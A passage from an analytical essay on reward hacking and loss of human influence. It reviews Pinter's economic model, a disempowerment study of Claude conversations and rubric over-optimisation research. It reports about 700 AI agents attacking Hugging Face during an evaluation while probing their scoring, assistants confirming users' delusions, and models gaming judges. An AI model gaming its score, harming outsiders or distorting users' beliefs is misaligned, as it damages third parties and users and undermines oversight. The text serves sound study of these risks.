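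OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

### Harm to outsiders

Pinter cites a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of the harm one firm's agents can do to others. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI attributed the attack to a large group of its own AI agents. METR investigated separately and found that about 700 agents took part during an evaluation, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were being scored.

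The incident shows that pursuing a score can harm an organisation that had no part in setting it. It was not a common loss in Pinter's sense, and a single case can't show how fast the risk of such a loss grows with diversion. It also fits poorly with his assumption that incidents are independent. If hundreds of agents can act together, the danger may depend as much on how they communicate as on how much capacity they divert.

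### Is human influence measurably falling?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost influence in ordinary use of Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, analysing 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

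Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a conversation rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured its potential to cause these problems. A conversation in which the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort her view of reality. A user hands over a value judgement when she asks the assistant to decide whether she is a good person, and an action when she sends her partner the messages it wrote, word for word.

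Severe cases were rare:

- Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer still, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000.
- In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 per cent, they showed signs of having taken an action that didn't fit their values.
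- Moderate or severe potential was present in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

At the same rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. For example, a user who regrets sending a message the assistant wrote may never tell the assistant.

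The study also tracks change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially from the middle of 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The rise also occurred within the most affected subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. For example, if better models make fewer basic mistakes, people will send fewer complaints about those mistakes, and troubling personal conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback.

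None of these rates corresponds exactly to human influence as the economic models use the term. The rate of delegated actions comes closest to people's share of decisions, but the study doesn't count the decisions people still make for themselves or measure their share of resources. High reliance also doesn't prove that users have lost the power to correct an assistant, because someone who relies on it for every message may still be able to stop. The study's definition also excludes the loss of a skill unless people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values.

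Anthropic published a more direct measure of delegated work in September 2026, reporting that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If the figure is accurate, people's share of one important kind of decision has fallen quickly at one company. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. A share of work also differs from a share of consequential decisions, such as which model to build. The measure doesn't show whether the supervisors could still find and reverse a serious mistake, nor does it imply that Claude's objective is misspecified.

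### The unmeasured parameters

Pinter's results depend on how much weight agents give to the proxy score, how quickly that score runs into diminishing returns, and how dangerous diversion is. The central answers he got from language models imply a single equilibrium, in which agents divert little even without a common risk. Adding the risk changes this only slightly. He qualifies this result with "for now" and treats the exercise as a way to make his assumptions explicit.

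The answers are opinions, not measurements. Language models learn from overlapping text, so several can agree without independent evidence. That text can't contain the true values if nobody has measured them. The models are also describing systems like themselves, and nothing shows that a model can accurately report how much weight it would give to passing a test.

A single measurement of diversion, however accurate, would not be enough to predict how diversion changes as capacity grows. Suppose an audit found that agents diverted 3 per cent of their capacity in an economy with no common risk. With Pinter's usual values for capacity and production, this would fit two weights on the proxy score equally well: about 0.027 if returns to the score diminish slowly (*b₀* = 0.1), or about 0.008 if they diminish fast (*b₀* = 0.01). If every firm doubled its capacity, agents would divert 6 per cent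 of it in the first case but still 3 per cent in the second. Researchers would need to observe agents at several levels of capacity, or several wages, to tell the two cases apart.

The risk of a common loss is even harder to estimate, because such losses would be rare. Ten years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a constant risk as high as 26 per cent a year. Ruling out a risk above 1.3 per cent a year, the top of the range implied by the language models' central answers, would take nearly 230 years without a common loss. Smaller incidents could provide evidence sooner, but only if there were a reliable estimate of how often they spread.

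### Where the comparison with real systems breaks down

The economic models give each AI agent a stable objective that it pursues in all circumstances. Training may produce something closer to a set of habits. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers grew more alike and began to follow templates. A model might learn, for instance, to begin every answer with a neat summary because judges reward good organisation. Such a habit would continue even if it no longer helped, so a change in wages or prices would not affect it until somebody retrained the model.

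Behaviour can also change with the wording of a request. Wyse and colleagues (2025), cited by Pinter, found that small changes to a prompt altered how often models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers. If the same applies to cheating, an agent has no single weight on the proxy score, and an average across prompts could hide the few situations where it diverts a lot. The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are less exposed to this problem because they cover any method of optimisation, but a system that only repeats its habits might never bring the proxy near its highest value.

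Developers also revise objectives, as the model with regular reviews allows. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the one before. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler revision, ignoring a random 30 or 50 per cent of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that no single trick earned a reward every time. On science questions, this reduced the fall from the peak from 21.5 points to 18.0 and 16.4 respectively, so most of the decline remained.

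Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to tell when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing it. The two probabilities converge while the model is learning to meet the rubric. With the cheap judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore detect the peak without paying for a panel. But the panel's score came from the same rubric, so the signal shows when the judge's mistakes begin to dominate training, not when qualities the rubric omits begin to suffer. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving throughout training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

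No study has yet traced the whole path from a misspecified objective to a loss of human influence. Sharma and colleagues come closest, treating users' approval as a possible proxy for users' interests. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than conversations in general. Ratings were also higher when users had adopted a distorted belief, perhaps because they hadn't noticed, but lower when they had acted against their values. Training an assistant on this approval might therefore make disempowering replies more common.

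The researchers tested part of that prediction with a preference model, which scores replies according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and used the model to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. Stronger selection did not clearly raise or lower the proportion of disempowering replies. However, choosing among 32 replies is mild optimisation, since Gao and colleagues chose among as many as 60,000. The test also did not examine whether people who received disempowering replies went on to make fewer decisions themselves or found it harder to stop relying on the assistant.
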